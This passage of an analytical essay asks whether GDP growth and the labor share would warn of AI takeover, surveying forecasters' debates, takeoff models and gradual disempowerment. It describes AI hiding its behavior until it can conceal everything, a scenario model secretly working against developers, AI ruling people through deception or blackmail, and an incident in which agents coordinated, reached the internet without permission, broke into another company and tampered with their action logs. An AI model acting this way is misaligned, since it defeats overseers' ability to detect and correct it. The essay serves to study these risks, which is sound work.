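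Concealment could produce another threshold. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators would expect them to notice a rebellion, so it would behave well until it was certain it could hide everything. A slight increase in ability would then change its behavior completely, with no small rebellion beforehand to alert people. Yudkowsky expects operators to mistake the waiting for good training. The AI may also do useful work while it waits, and the national accounts would include that work without any indication of why the AI was behaving well.

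Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, listed the conditions that must hold for Christiano's four-year doubling to happen. AI capable of doubling the economy must exist at least four years before superintelligence does. Developers must choose to build it and apply it to many ordinary industries instead of to further research. Regulators must let them. Kokotajlo found this persuasive. He put the probability of a fast takeoff at about 70 percent in the ordinary sense of the term, and about 85 percent as defined by the doubling test. But a list of conditions can make almost any event look improbable, and these conditions are related. If AI could double the economy, the profits would give developers a strong motive to deploy it and governments a strong motive to permit it.

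### Christiano's replies

Christiano thought the argument from regulation applied to too little of the economy. AI could improve factories, solar panels, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines, and he thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build them. Google alone was then about 1 percent of the US economy, and he imagined it and its peers reaching 10 to 20 percent before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky accepted that lightly regulated products such as coding tools and AI companions might earn very large sums, but he doubted they would spread widely enough to double the economy.

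Christiano held that earlier systems could do almost as well at anything the most dangerous system can do. If an AI can improve itself to superintelligence in a day, an AI built years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have got there first. He expected the time in which AI doubles the pace of research to shrink in steps, perhaps from a year to six months to three. He also thought that if someone could end the world with an obscure prototype, other obscure prototypes should occasionally turn into products worth $100 billion a year, which he did not see happening. Yudkowsky replied that regulation suppresses the products, and that important inventions often come from corners of a field where few people are investing. For example, the Wright brothers' aircraft accounted for very little of the world's spending on transport.

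Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on, since both expected the near future to look fairly ordinary. They did give probabilities that AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent and Christiano gave 8 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, which should move an undecided reader to odds of about two to one in favor of Yudkowsky's view. However, Christiano had remarked that such a medal might come well before any massive economic impact, so the result is better evidence about how fast AI improves than about whether growth accelerates before a takeover.

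Christiano is the best-known defender of the view that faster growth will precede powerful AI. In the same exchange, he said it was very likely that world output would grow by 10 percent in some year before a catastrophe, but conceded that this "might be too late to be helpful" as a warning. Yudkowsky said his model was compatible with a year of 10 percent growth, though he would take it as a sign that Christiano was right.

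### The argument after 2024

In 2024, Kokotajlo restated his 2020 argument without relying on political intrigue or expensive advisers. He argued that if superintelligence is only a few years away, weaker AI has no time to double the economy first. Once superintelligence exists, he expects output to double in a year or less. This version is simpler and depends almost entirely on when superintelligence arrives. It also proves less, because weaker AI could still raise growth to 6 or 8 percent before then. Such growth would fall short of the doubling test but would be hard to miss.

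Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to work like the human brain, expects no such rise from the kind of AI that worries him. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) assumes that language models will never become superintelligent and that somebody will instead discover a different and much more powerful kind of learning algorithm. As evidence that one exists, Byrnes cites the human brain, which fits into a small genome and invented science and rockets without any redesign. He thinks the new kind of AI would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, and perhaps within a single training run. He thinks crossing that gap might take no more than 30 person-years of research, compared with the millions he estimates for the same stage in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that itself features a very fast takeoff.

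In Byrnes's account, nobody deploys the new AI before it is dangerous. Until shortly before then, language models are better at everything it can do, so it has no customers. Training it takes little computing power, so its developers are under no pressure to earn revenue, and their engineers' time is better spent improving it than turning the current version into a product. Superintelligence therefore arrives in a world much like today's, and Byrnes explicitly rejects Christiano's prediction that economic output will first double over four years. Language models might add to growth in the meantime, but that growth would come from a different technology and would not be evidence about the new AI.

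The critic who extended Christiano's arguments to new kinds of AI also gave reasons to expect the early versions to be useful and to need a lot of computation. Developers could get useful work out of them sooner by combining them with language models or training them partly to imitate people. At first they might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain to match top experts, and making them efficient would take a while. The critic expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research with a much bigger machine more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. Byrnes cites AlphaZero, which taught itself board games and needed little extra research to go from skilled to superhuman. The critic replies that AI took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go, and estimates that going from a skilled human level to far beyond the best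 players takes 30 to 300 times more computation.

They mainly disagree about whether anything would hold the new AI back once it started to work. Byrnes says he can't think of a bottleneck that would last, while the critic points to efficiency. Nobody can settle this by experiment until such an algorithm exists. Meanwhile, Byrnes's premise about language models has become harder to defend. He expected them to remain research aids, like search engines, and he used the Riemann hypothesis to show how long a problem can go unsolved despite well-rewarded effort. A proof found with AI settled that problem in November 2026. If language models can do work of that kind, they might also discover the algorithm he fears. Byrnes had considered this and was not sure it mattered, because the danger he describes begins after the discovery, whether people or language models make it.

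*AI 2027* gives the most detailed timeline. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI mainly to do AI research but puts a cheap and very capable model on sale in July 2027. By September a more powerful internal model, Agent-4, is secretly working against its developers. Tests turn up suspicious evidence and an employee leaks it, but in October an oversight committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using the model. By December its successor is advising senior officials and GDP is "ballooning". The narrator calls that month probably the last in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. Growth becomes "stratospheric" in 2028, and the AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030.

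So the boom comes about two and a half years before the visible takeover, but at almost the same moment as the loss of control. The warning would arrive even later, because the first US estimate of growth for the last quarter of 2027 would normally be published near the end of January 2028. The scenario's other ending, in which people stay in control, branches off at the October vote, before the December boom, so anyone who wanted to change the outcome had to act on what the company's own tests had found.

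*AI 2027* differs from Yudkowsky's scenario, in which growth never accelerates while people are alive to measure it. In *AI 2027*, growth speeds up by about one and a half orders of magnitude over a few years. Starting from 3 percent a year, that means roughly 95 percent, or an economy that doubles about once a year. Kokotajlo co-wrote the scenario, so it is not independent support for his argument, although it drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It is better read as a check that his argument can be told as a coherent story that includes a real boom.

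The boom also does some harm in the story by discrediting the people who had predicted disaster. As medicines and inventions arrive every week in 2028 and displaced workers receive generous support, these people are mocked, and some decide they were wrong. A government that had been relying on growth as its warning sign would see the fastest growth in history, and its voters would mostly be pleased.

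## When a falling labor share is part of the danger

People could also lose control during a boom without any AI plotting against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people fairly well mostly because they need people's work, and that AI could end that need. If so, a falling labor share would reflect some of the harm as it happened.

### How people would lose influence

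Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures mostly produce things people want, although nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence just because they are needed, since a country that lets its workers starve soon has no economy. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen it missing.

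Farmers, drivers and baristas make a cup of coffee for wages, and the customer can pay for it because somebody values the customer's own work. If AI could do all these jobs more cheaply, firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that didn't. Firms can also copy an AI worker at will, and they pay no payroll tax on it. People would stop training for jobs they expected to lose, which would make them easier to replace. Income would shift from wages to capital, and consumers who had lived on wages would have less influence over what the economy produces.

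Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, which gives citizens some leverage. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. If its police were automated, they would not refuse orders. Harmful ideas in a culture have so far needed living people to spread them, which has limited the damage. AI could spread them without that limit.

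Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying. A government can tax those companies and support everyone else, but people then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. All of this can happen without an AI that seeks power, even if each system does what its user asked.

GDP could look excellent in two dangerous outcomes. In the milder one, people grow richer while their share of income and influence shrinks toward zero. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

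Kulveit and colleagues therefore want governments to track the labor share and, separately, AI's share of GDP, which national accounts currently include in capital's share. They also propose measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends unsupervised, how much popular content it produces, and what part it plays in lawmaking and security. Measures of AI's decisions look more useful than its share of GDP, which depends on prices. An AI that chose all of a bakery's suppliers for $20 a month would have a good deal of control but add almost nothing to AI's share of GDP.

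### Objections to the argument

Tom Davidson makes the most direct objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that even if nobody earned wages, humans would by default still own the capital. A labor share of zero would then mean that a few people had become extremely powerful, not that everyone had lost power. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI are about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

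Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Ownership also depends on a state willing to enforce it. A worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives on dividends loses their income along with their assets. Still, Davidson seems right that Kulveit and colleagues do not show how the people at the top would lose control of AI that serves them faithfully. That gap hardly matters for most other people. Trammell and Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 percent held no stocks in 2022, so their economic influence comes almost entirely from their work.

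Davidson also thinks society could deal with the problem as it emerged, because it would emerge slowly. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out organized opposition, which might begin before the disruption does because people act on what they expect. But Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose the ability to resist. A general strike would be a much weaker threat if workers earned a twentieth of national income instead of half. A falling labor share is therefore more useful as a warning if the fall begins early, while people can still resist.

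### Whether the labor share would fall in time

Whether AI lowers the labor share depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms can swap one input for another. Inputs are substitutes when the elasticity is above one and complements when it is below one, in which case having much more of one makes the other scarce and expensive. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models labor and AI as inputs and finds that more AI lowers the labor share only if the elasticity is above one, and raises it if the elasticity is below one. In that model, more AI still raises wages when the elasticity is below about 3, so a falling labor share need not mean falling pay.

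Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into tasks, some of which machines can do. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, and productivity set to one, their formula for output becomes

Y = 1 ÷ [Φ² ÷ K + (1 − Φ)² ÷ L]

where Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, K is machine input and L is labor. The formula holds as long as labor is scarcer than machines. The labor share is the second term in the brackets divided by the sum of both. The table sets L at one, lets machines do half of all tasks, and compares elasticities of 0.5 and 2.

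| Machine input | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Labor share, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 2 | Labor share, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 50% | 2.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 3.6 | 91% | 8.7 | 24% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 99% | 60.5 | 9% |

When tasks are complements, a hundred times as many machines only doubles output, because people still have to do the other half of the work. Firms compete for workers, and nearly all income goes to wages. Trammell and Patel compare the machines' owners to oasis owners who keep digging until the desert is a swamp. They have far more water to sell, but its price has fallen so much that they earn less. In practice, investors would stop buying machines well before they had a hundred times as many, unless machines kept getting cheaper or better, as computers have. When tasks are substitutes, the labor share falls from the start.

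Now keep machine input at 100 and the elasticity at 0.5, and let machines learn more of the tasks.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Labor share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 99% | 3.9 |
| 80% | 21.6 | 86% | 18.6 |
| 90% | 55.2 | 55% | 30.5 |
| 95% | 86.8 | 22% | 18.8 |
| 99% | 101.0 | 1% | 1.0 |

Most of the labor share's collapse comes while the last fifth of tasks is being automated. At 90 percent automation the labor share is 55 percent, which would look fairly ordinary, but output is 14 times what it was at 50 percent automation. In this economy, GDP gives a much earlier warning than the labor share.

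When machines are scarce, the labor share can be a clearer signal than output growth, even though tasks are complements. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with machines able to do 61 percent of tasks, a machine input of 4.6 and a labor share of 66 percent. If software suddenly extended automation to 70 percent of tasks and nobody built more machines, the labor share would drop to 46 percent while output rose only 19 percent. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a different model, in which the capital share rises because the spread of automation to new tasks outweighs the growing scarcity of human work.

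So the labor share depends on a race between automating tasks and building machines. Korinek and Suh work out the long run for an economy in which some tasks always remain for people, but ever fewer of them. With the numbers they use in their simulations, the labor share settles at about 57 percent if the remaining human tasks shrink by 1 percent a year, and at about 29 percent if they shrink by 5 percent. At 9 percent or more it goes to zero. (For rates between 9 and 18 percent, the paper's proposition has the labor share going to one. This must be a slip, because wages there grow more slowly than output.)

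In their simulations of full automation, wages collapse with little warning. When machines learn every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. When it takes five years, the collapse comes after about three. In another simulation, a burst of automation sharply lowers wages but leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, and wages begin to recover around the ninth year. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) also simulates a dip, after which the labor share settles anywhere from 40 to 60 percent, depending on how many new tasks people find to do. Early in the decline, an observer could not tell which of these paths the economy was on.

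*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes an economy in which AI can do all valuable work, given enough computing power. Growth eventually stalls without bottleneck work, such as producing energy, but can continue without supplementary work, such as live performance. In this economy, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. A worker's pay then can't exceed the cost of the computation that could replace them, and because computing power keeps growing while the workforce does not, the labor share goes to zero. Total wages still end up no lower than before AI, provided that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources.

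The labor share could stay high long after AI had learned every job if AI needed as much computation as a brain to do the same work. Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of one brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸, so billions of brains have thousands to millions of times the capacity of today's computers. If AI needed far less computation than a brain, the labor share would fall sooner. Restrepo expects a smooth transition if computing power is the constraint. If algorithms are the constraint, workers with the last skill that machines lack may earn a large premium until a program acquires it.

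In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a single model also gives very different results, depending on which tasks people keep. The labor share goes to zero if machines take over every task, and to one if people keep a fixed set of tasks forever. It stays at about two thirds if the set of human tasks keeps shrinking but never disappears.

Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which consistently found that capital does not easily replace labor in the US economy. They therefore think the labor share could rise before it collapses. But those estimates come from 1961 to 2017, when machines could not do most of what people do. Advanced AI would change how easily capital can replace labor, so it is risky to infer from past data that the labor share will hold up.

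### Why the series is hard to read

The US labor share was falling long before modern AI. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) finds that the Bureau of Labor Statistics series has dropped about 19 percent from its 1960 peak, and attributes this to globalization and automation, then to the rise of very large and profitable "superstar" firms. Restrepo notes that the decline of the past 40 years was especially large in manufacturing and retail. Yet Kulveit and colleagues, using international data, describe the US labor share as remarkably stable at around 60 percent for more than a century. Because researchers disagree about whether the share has fallen much in the last 60 years, a few years of faster decline would be weak evidence of dangerous AI.

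The labor share can fall for several reasons unrelated to AI taking people's work. For example, if the bakery in the bread country drives out its competitors and charges 10 percent more for the same bread, output measured in money rises from $100 million to $110 million. With wages still at $60 million, the labor share drops from 60 percent to 54.5 percent.

Depreciation can mislead in the same direction. Suppose $10 million of the original output goes to replace worn-out equipment, leaving the owners $30 million. The bakery then buys AI chips that wear out fast, output rises to $115 million, and replacement costs rise to $25 million. The usual labor share falls from 60 to 52 percent, but the owners still keep $30 million, and labor's share of income after depreciation is still two thirds. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) includes the rate of depreciation among the things that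 get conflated in arguments about AI and inequality.

Housing also makes the labor share harder to interpret, because national accounts treat rent as capital income and include an estimated rent for people who own their homes. Higher rents can therefore lower the labor share of the whole economy without any automation. Trammell and Patel cite work by the economist Matthew Rognlie on twentieth-century Britain and France. If capital and labor are complements, the amount of capital and its share of income should move in opposite directions. In these two countries they seemed not to, until Rognlie left out housing and adjusted for depreciation and the prices of capital goods.

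Self-employed people's earnings are also hard to classify, since they mix pay for work with a return on equipment. One common method values their time at what employees earn. If employees earn $30 an hour, a self-employed baker who makes $90,000 from 2,000 hours of work counts as receiving $60,000 in wages and $30,000 in capital income. If an AI bookkeeper helps the baker make $110,000 in the same hours, the method counts the extra $20,000 as capital income, even though a worker received it.

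Finally, agencies revise wages and output as fuller records arrive. If the first estimate puts wages 1 percent too low and output 1 percent too high, correcting both raises a labor share of 60 percent by about 1.2 percentage points. That equals roughly six years of decline at the average rate since 1960.

### Which dangers the labor share would register

The labor share is a coincident indicator of one part of gradual disempowerment, the loss of the bargaining power people have because employers need them. It doesn't show who gains, because it falls by the same amount whether the income goes to millions of pension savers or to five people. Anyone worried about concentrated power therefore also needs data on ownership.

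The labor share would mostly not reflect the political and cultural parts of the argument. Soldiers and police officers earn a small fraction of all wages, so a government could replace all of them with machines and barely change the figure. The US business-sector series leaves out government. If people let AI choose their news, friends and opinions, that would not change the labor share either.

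The labor share would give a late warning of a sudden takeover, and could be falsely reassuring. The economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that the tasks AI can't yet do hold back its benefits but may hasten its dangers. AI that is superhuman at software could help someone attack the financial system or a virology lab while most other work still needs people. If tasks are complements, the labor share might be at its highest then.

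Even for gradual disempowerment, a coincident indicator gives useful warning only if the decline is slow. If the labor share fell by two points a year from 60 percent, and people could still reverse the process until it reached 30, they would have 15 years. In the complementary economy above, the labor share falls from 55 to 22 percent while machines learn just 5 percent of the tasks. Nobody knows how far it can fall before people can no longer reverse the process, and Kulveit and colleagues list finding that threshold among the open research questions.

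## How much of the economy AI would have to run before it could take over

Ordinary growth figures would be reassuring if AI had to run most of the economy before it could take over. How much it would have to run depends on what it wants to do with people. An AI that meant to kill everyone would first need machines that could do all the work it depends on, while one that ruled through people could leave most of that work to them.

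### Surviving without people

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a self-sufficient AI population as a new forecasting milestone in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, partly because people had weakened the meaning of "artificial general intelligence". Such a population is a set of AI systems, plus the chips, power supply, factories and robots that sustain them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

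To meet this standard, robots would have to maintain power lines and buildings just to keep the existing chips running. To multiply, the AIs could at first make their own code more efficient and fit more copies on the same chips. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power plants. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

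The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. If AI could run the power grid but people still maintained it, the AIs might not be able to build enough robots in time after the people died. Cotra doubts that deployment would lag ability by more than a couple of years, because the AI industry is lightly regulated and eager to automate itself. There would probably also be a period when robots were everywhere, a few people still did odd jobs, and nobody could tell whether the AIs still needed them.

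An AI that killed everyone before reaching this point would also end itself, so a great deal has to happen in the physical world before that kind of takeover. People should be able to see it happening, though not necessarily in GDP. Suppose the AIs needed 10 million extra robots at $50,000 each. The total would be $500 billion, or half a percent of annual world output of roughly $100 trillion. Spread over two years, that spending would add about a quarter of a percentage point to growth in the first year and nothing in the second. The increase would be noticeable in robot shipments but might not be in world growth. The mines, chip plants and power stations would cost much more, unless the AIs could use existing ones.

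### Ruling through people

Cotra also thinks AI could plausibly take over and stay firmly in control while people still did key physical tasks. Human rulers have always depended on other people's labor. An AI that persuaded, deceived or blackmailed the right people would need computers to run on, a way to communicate and perhaps some money, but no robots.

AI systems have already escaped their operators' limits on a small scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This was far from a takeover, but the agents needed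 no share of the economy beyond the computers they already had. Christiano argues in the November interview with Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data center could be so capable that people would have very little chance of controlling it.

An AI that still needed people would be vulnerable, since the workers who maintain the grid could cut off its power. But they would have to realize that something was wrong and agree to act, and meanwhile they might be building their own replacements. Cotra notes that AIs could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into supplying the infrastructure, perhaps secretly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra guesses that AI will outperform the best experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. Such AI could use human workers to build robots, and might run its entire supply chain within a year or two.

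The need for self-sufficiency therefore limits how early extinction could come, but not how early the point of no return could. Suppose, with invented dates, that a misaligned AI gains hidden control of its developers in 2031. People spend the next three years building robots and power plants that they believe are for their own benefit, and in 2034 the machines can keep running without people. An industrial boom that showed up in the statistics in 2032 would come two years before the earliest possible extinction, but a year after the point of no return.

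### A shortcut through AI research

The AI in these scenarios is much better at strategy and deception than today's systems. Developers could build such AI without first deploying AI across the economy, if they used their existing systems mainly to improve AI. In his reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano conceded that AI progress might speed up significantly once AI did the work of millions of people, rather than billions, if half of all AI labor went into AI research.

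The difference arises because so few people do AI research. Suppose the world has about 3.5 billion workers, and about 5 million of them work on AI. If AI labor were spread across jobs in the same proportions as human labor, doubling the work on AI would take AI labor equivalent to 3.5 billion people. If half of the AI labor went into AI research, the equivalent of 10 million people would be enough.

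The half in research would equal 5 million people, or 0.14 percent of the world's workers. Its share of world output depends on how one values the work. Christiano expected wages in AI to be at least 10 and perhaps 100 times the typical wage. The table applies those multiples to average output per worker.

| AI labor in AI research, in human equivalents | Share of world output at typical value | At 10 times typical value | At 100 times typical value |
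|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 0.06% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| 5 million | 0.14% | 1.4% | 14% |
| 20 million | 0.6% | 5.7% | 57% |

At 3 percent annual growth, world output rises by 0.14 percent in about 17 days. The figures in the last column would be impossible to miss, but the largest are unrealistic. AI researchers are expensive because they are scarce, and adding 20 million more would end the scarcity.

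Official figures would probably show less than the table does. National accounts generally value a company's in-house research at cost, and AI labor could cost much less than it is worth. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. At that ratio, work worth 1.4 percent of world output would count as only 0.14 percent in the accounts.

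A single company may already have enough computers for this. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models produce). In one set of tests, models used an average of 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, so

10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

That is 20 million, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's models, and that it could use all the computing power OpenAI now uses to serve customers. If OpenAI did switch all of that computing power to research, the first effect in the national accounts might be a drop in its sales.

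### Three feedback loops

AI research is only one way AI could help make more and better AI. Davidson's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes improvements in software, chip technology and chip production. These improvements would affect very different statistics.

| What AI improves | What limits the speed | What would move first |
|---|---|---|
| Software, including algorithms and training data | Experiments and training runs | AI companies' spending on computing; hardly anything in GDP |
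| Chip technology | Testing new designs and adapting factories to them | Chipmakers' research spending and the price of computing power |
| Chip production, including factories, materials and power | Construction and the supply of machines and robots | Investment, construction and electricity use, then GDP |

A company can run better software almost immediately on the chips it already owns. Better chips would raise real output mainly through the deflator. If a new chip costs the same as the old one but does twice as much, and statisticians adjust fully for quality, real chip output doubles while spending stays the same. Chips are too small a part of the economy for this to change GDP growth much at first. Only chip production requires people or robots to build a great deal, and a self-sufficient AI population would have to automate that loop. If the labor share fell, it would probably also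 fall at this stage, as machines replaced many workers.

So how useful growth is as a warning depends heavily on how far software can improve without more chips. If software progress soon stalls, developers will have to expand the physical economy to make AI much more powerful, and that expansion might show up in the statistics. If software keeps improving, AI could become superintelligent before any of the main economic statistics moved.

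### The evidence for an explosion in software alone

Chan and colleagues published an assessment of this possibility in September 2026. Its 22 authors include Davidson and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, so it isn't an outside check on what those people already believed. The group concludes that a software explosion is possible and fits the existing evidence, but doesn't estimate its probability.

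Their model describes the growth of software quality, A, as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the amount of research labor, λ measures how much extra labor helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r = λ ÷ β is above one.

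Chan and colleagues take their numbers from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which means that each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster than today after about 17 months. By then, a firm that needed three years to adopt a new AI system would be less than halfway through adopting the one that set off the explosion.

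This result is fragile. In two of the three areas, the 90 percent range for r extends below one, to 0.73 and 0.38, and at those values progress would fade. The data also come from years when computing power was growing very fast, so some of the gains credited to software may have come from more chips. Economists have tested models of this kind on industries that improve by a few percent a year, not on explosive growth.

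The calculation also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments must grow with the largest training runs, but it might if small experiments can predict what will work at full scale. Training runs that take three months or more could also slow progress, and nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate.

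Davidson's estimate was lower than the simple model implies. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, he thought in March 2025 that AI would most likely make three years of progress in one year, and that ten years' worth was possible. Even three years' worth could be dangerous if AI was already close to being able to take over.

Even if a software explosion happened, it might not raise output quickly. Chan and colleagues point out that superhuman AI would still have to wait for scientific experiments, specialized materials and regulators. They offer this as a reason the effects might be milder than people fear. But these delays would also make growth a less reliable warning, because they would keep GDP near its trend while AI became far more capable.

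### The case for broad automation

Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's 2025 *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI would transform ordinary work first. Their first point is that research contributes little to growth. US labor productivity rose about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. Research funded by private firms accounted for around 0.2 percentage points of that and publicly funded research for perhaps as much again, which together is about a fifth. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor, so automating ordinary jobs could earn far more than automating research.

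Erdil and Barnett also judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do, and only one of the five most important, require nothing beyond abstract reasoning. The others involve things like handling toxic materials or directing studies. They argue that by the time AI could do a researcher's whole job, it could already do most other people's. They therefore expect large numbers of people to lose their jobs in several waves of automation before AI causes explosive growth. If they are right, it would be obvious that something extraordinary was happening without looking at GDP figures.

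They also argue that research needs computing power as well as researchers, and that one can't easily replace the other. Studies of US manufacturing put the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital at about 0.7. Epoch AI calculates that if the figure were similar for research, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. A simple version of the calculation gives researchers and computing equal weight, then adds unlimited researchers while holding computing fixed. Research can then become at most about five times faster with an elasticity of 0.7, twice as fast with 0.5, and about 500 times faster with 0.9. At one or above, there is no limit. Epoch AI knows of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so an argument that depends on it can't settle the question for either side.

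The argument about value has the least to do with takeover of the three. AI that only improved other AI could add little to GDP and still leave one company, or one misaligned system, much more powerful than everyone else. Erdil and Barnett may well be right about where most of the money will come from, but an AI does not need most of that money to take over.

The argument about skills does concern timing, but medical scientists are a poor model for AI researchers, who do nearly all their work on computers. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first work AI takes over, because success is often easy to measure, the competitive advantage is large, and AI companies know their own work best. Patel points out that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but can't edit his videos. He thinks AI is still worse than people at almost everything.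 He roughly estimates that information technology is 1 percent of the economy, and that the well-defined coding tasks AI is best at are a small part of that. AI could therefore take over a large part of the work behind AI progress while most jobs stayed the same.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that somebody has to define a measure of success before AI can improve on it, and that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures AI can't game. Patel answers that good general measures exist, such as how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. That answer is reasonable for learning ability but less convincing for research judgment, such as knowing which experiment is worth a month of scarce computing time.

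The computing argument has held up best, and Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, still relies on something like it. In a November 27 debate with Kokotajlo, hosted by Patel, Erdil described a software explosion as AI making far better use of a fixed pool of computing power and real-world data, with gains compounding through many orders of magnitude. Their disagreement about how likely this is accounts for most of the difference in their odds of superhuman AI before 2029. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give a software explosion more than a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

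Erdil's current median forecast for the full automation of remote work is 2040, much sooner than the roughly 30 years Erdil predicted in an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. This view still implies that growth will probably have time to respond before AI becomes superintelligent. But if there is even a 10 percent chance of a software explosion within three years, a government that watched only growth would be taking a large risk.

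### Observations that would favor each side

Ordinary growth today is little help in choosing between these views. People who expect broad automation think it has barely begun, and people who expect a software explosion think growth would look ordinary until very late. Other observations would be more informative:

- **Fixed computing power.** A developer could hold the computing power for experiments constant and add AI researchers. If progress sped up roughly in line with their number, a software explosion would look much more likely. If it soon leveled off, Erdil and Barnett's argument would be stronger, and so would the case for watching chip factories and electricity use.
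- **The order in which jobs go.** Mass layoffs in several ordinary industries before AI can do research unaided would favor broad automation. AI that matched the best AI researchers while still failing at routine office work would favor the research shortcut. Late 2026 looks more like the second. METR, an independent evaluator, has found that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic, according to Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*.
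- **Who gets the best models.** If companies sell their best systems widely, output should reflect what AI can do, after a delay. If they keep them for their own research, it won't. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 17 expected companies or governments to reserve advanced coding and research systems increasingly for internal use. They commonly mentioned competition and scarce computing power as reasons. Those who expected public release mostly pointed to the need for revenue. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so these numbers say little about AI researchers in general.
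- **Robots and power plants.** If AI companies began building supply chains that could run without people, that would be evidence of progress toward self-sufficiency. If they didn't, it would be some reassurance about extinction but very little about loss of control.

Outsiders can see layoffs and factories, but they mostly can't see how a company divides its computing power between running experiments and running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures. Results from a fixed-computing experiment would be especially valuable before full automation. On the central estimates above, people would have about 17 months after full automation before progress was ten times faster.

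## How long a new AI capability takes to reach published statistics

Growth figures could give warning in the 17 months after full automation only if people put the new AI to work, the effects reached the national accounts, and economists could distinguish them from ordinary noise. Programming is a good example for tracing these steps, because AI is unusually strong at it and programmers leave detailed records of their work.

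### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined public records with internal Microsoft data on who used which AI tools. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

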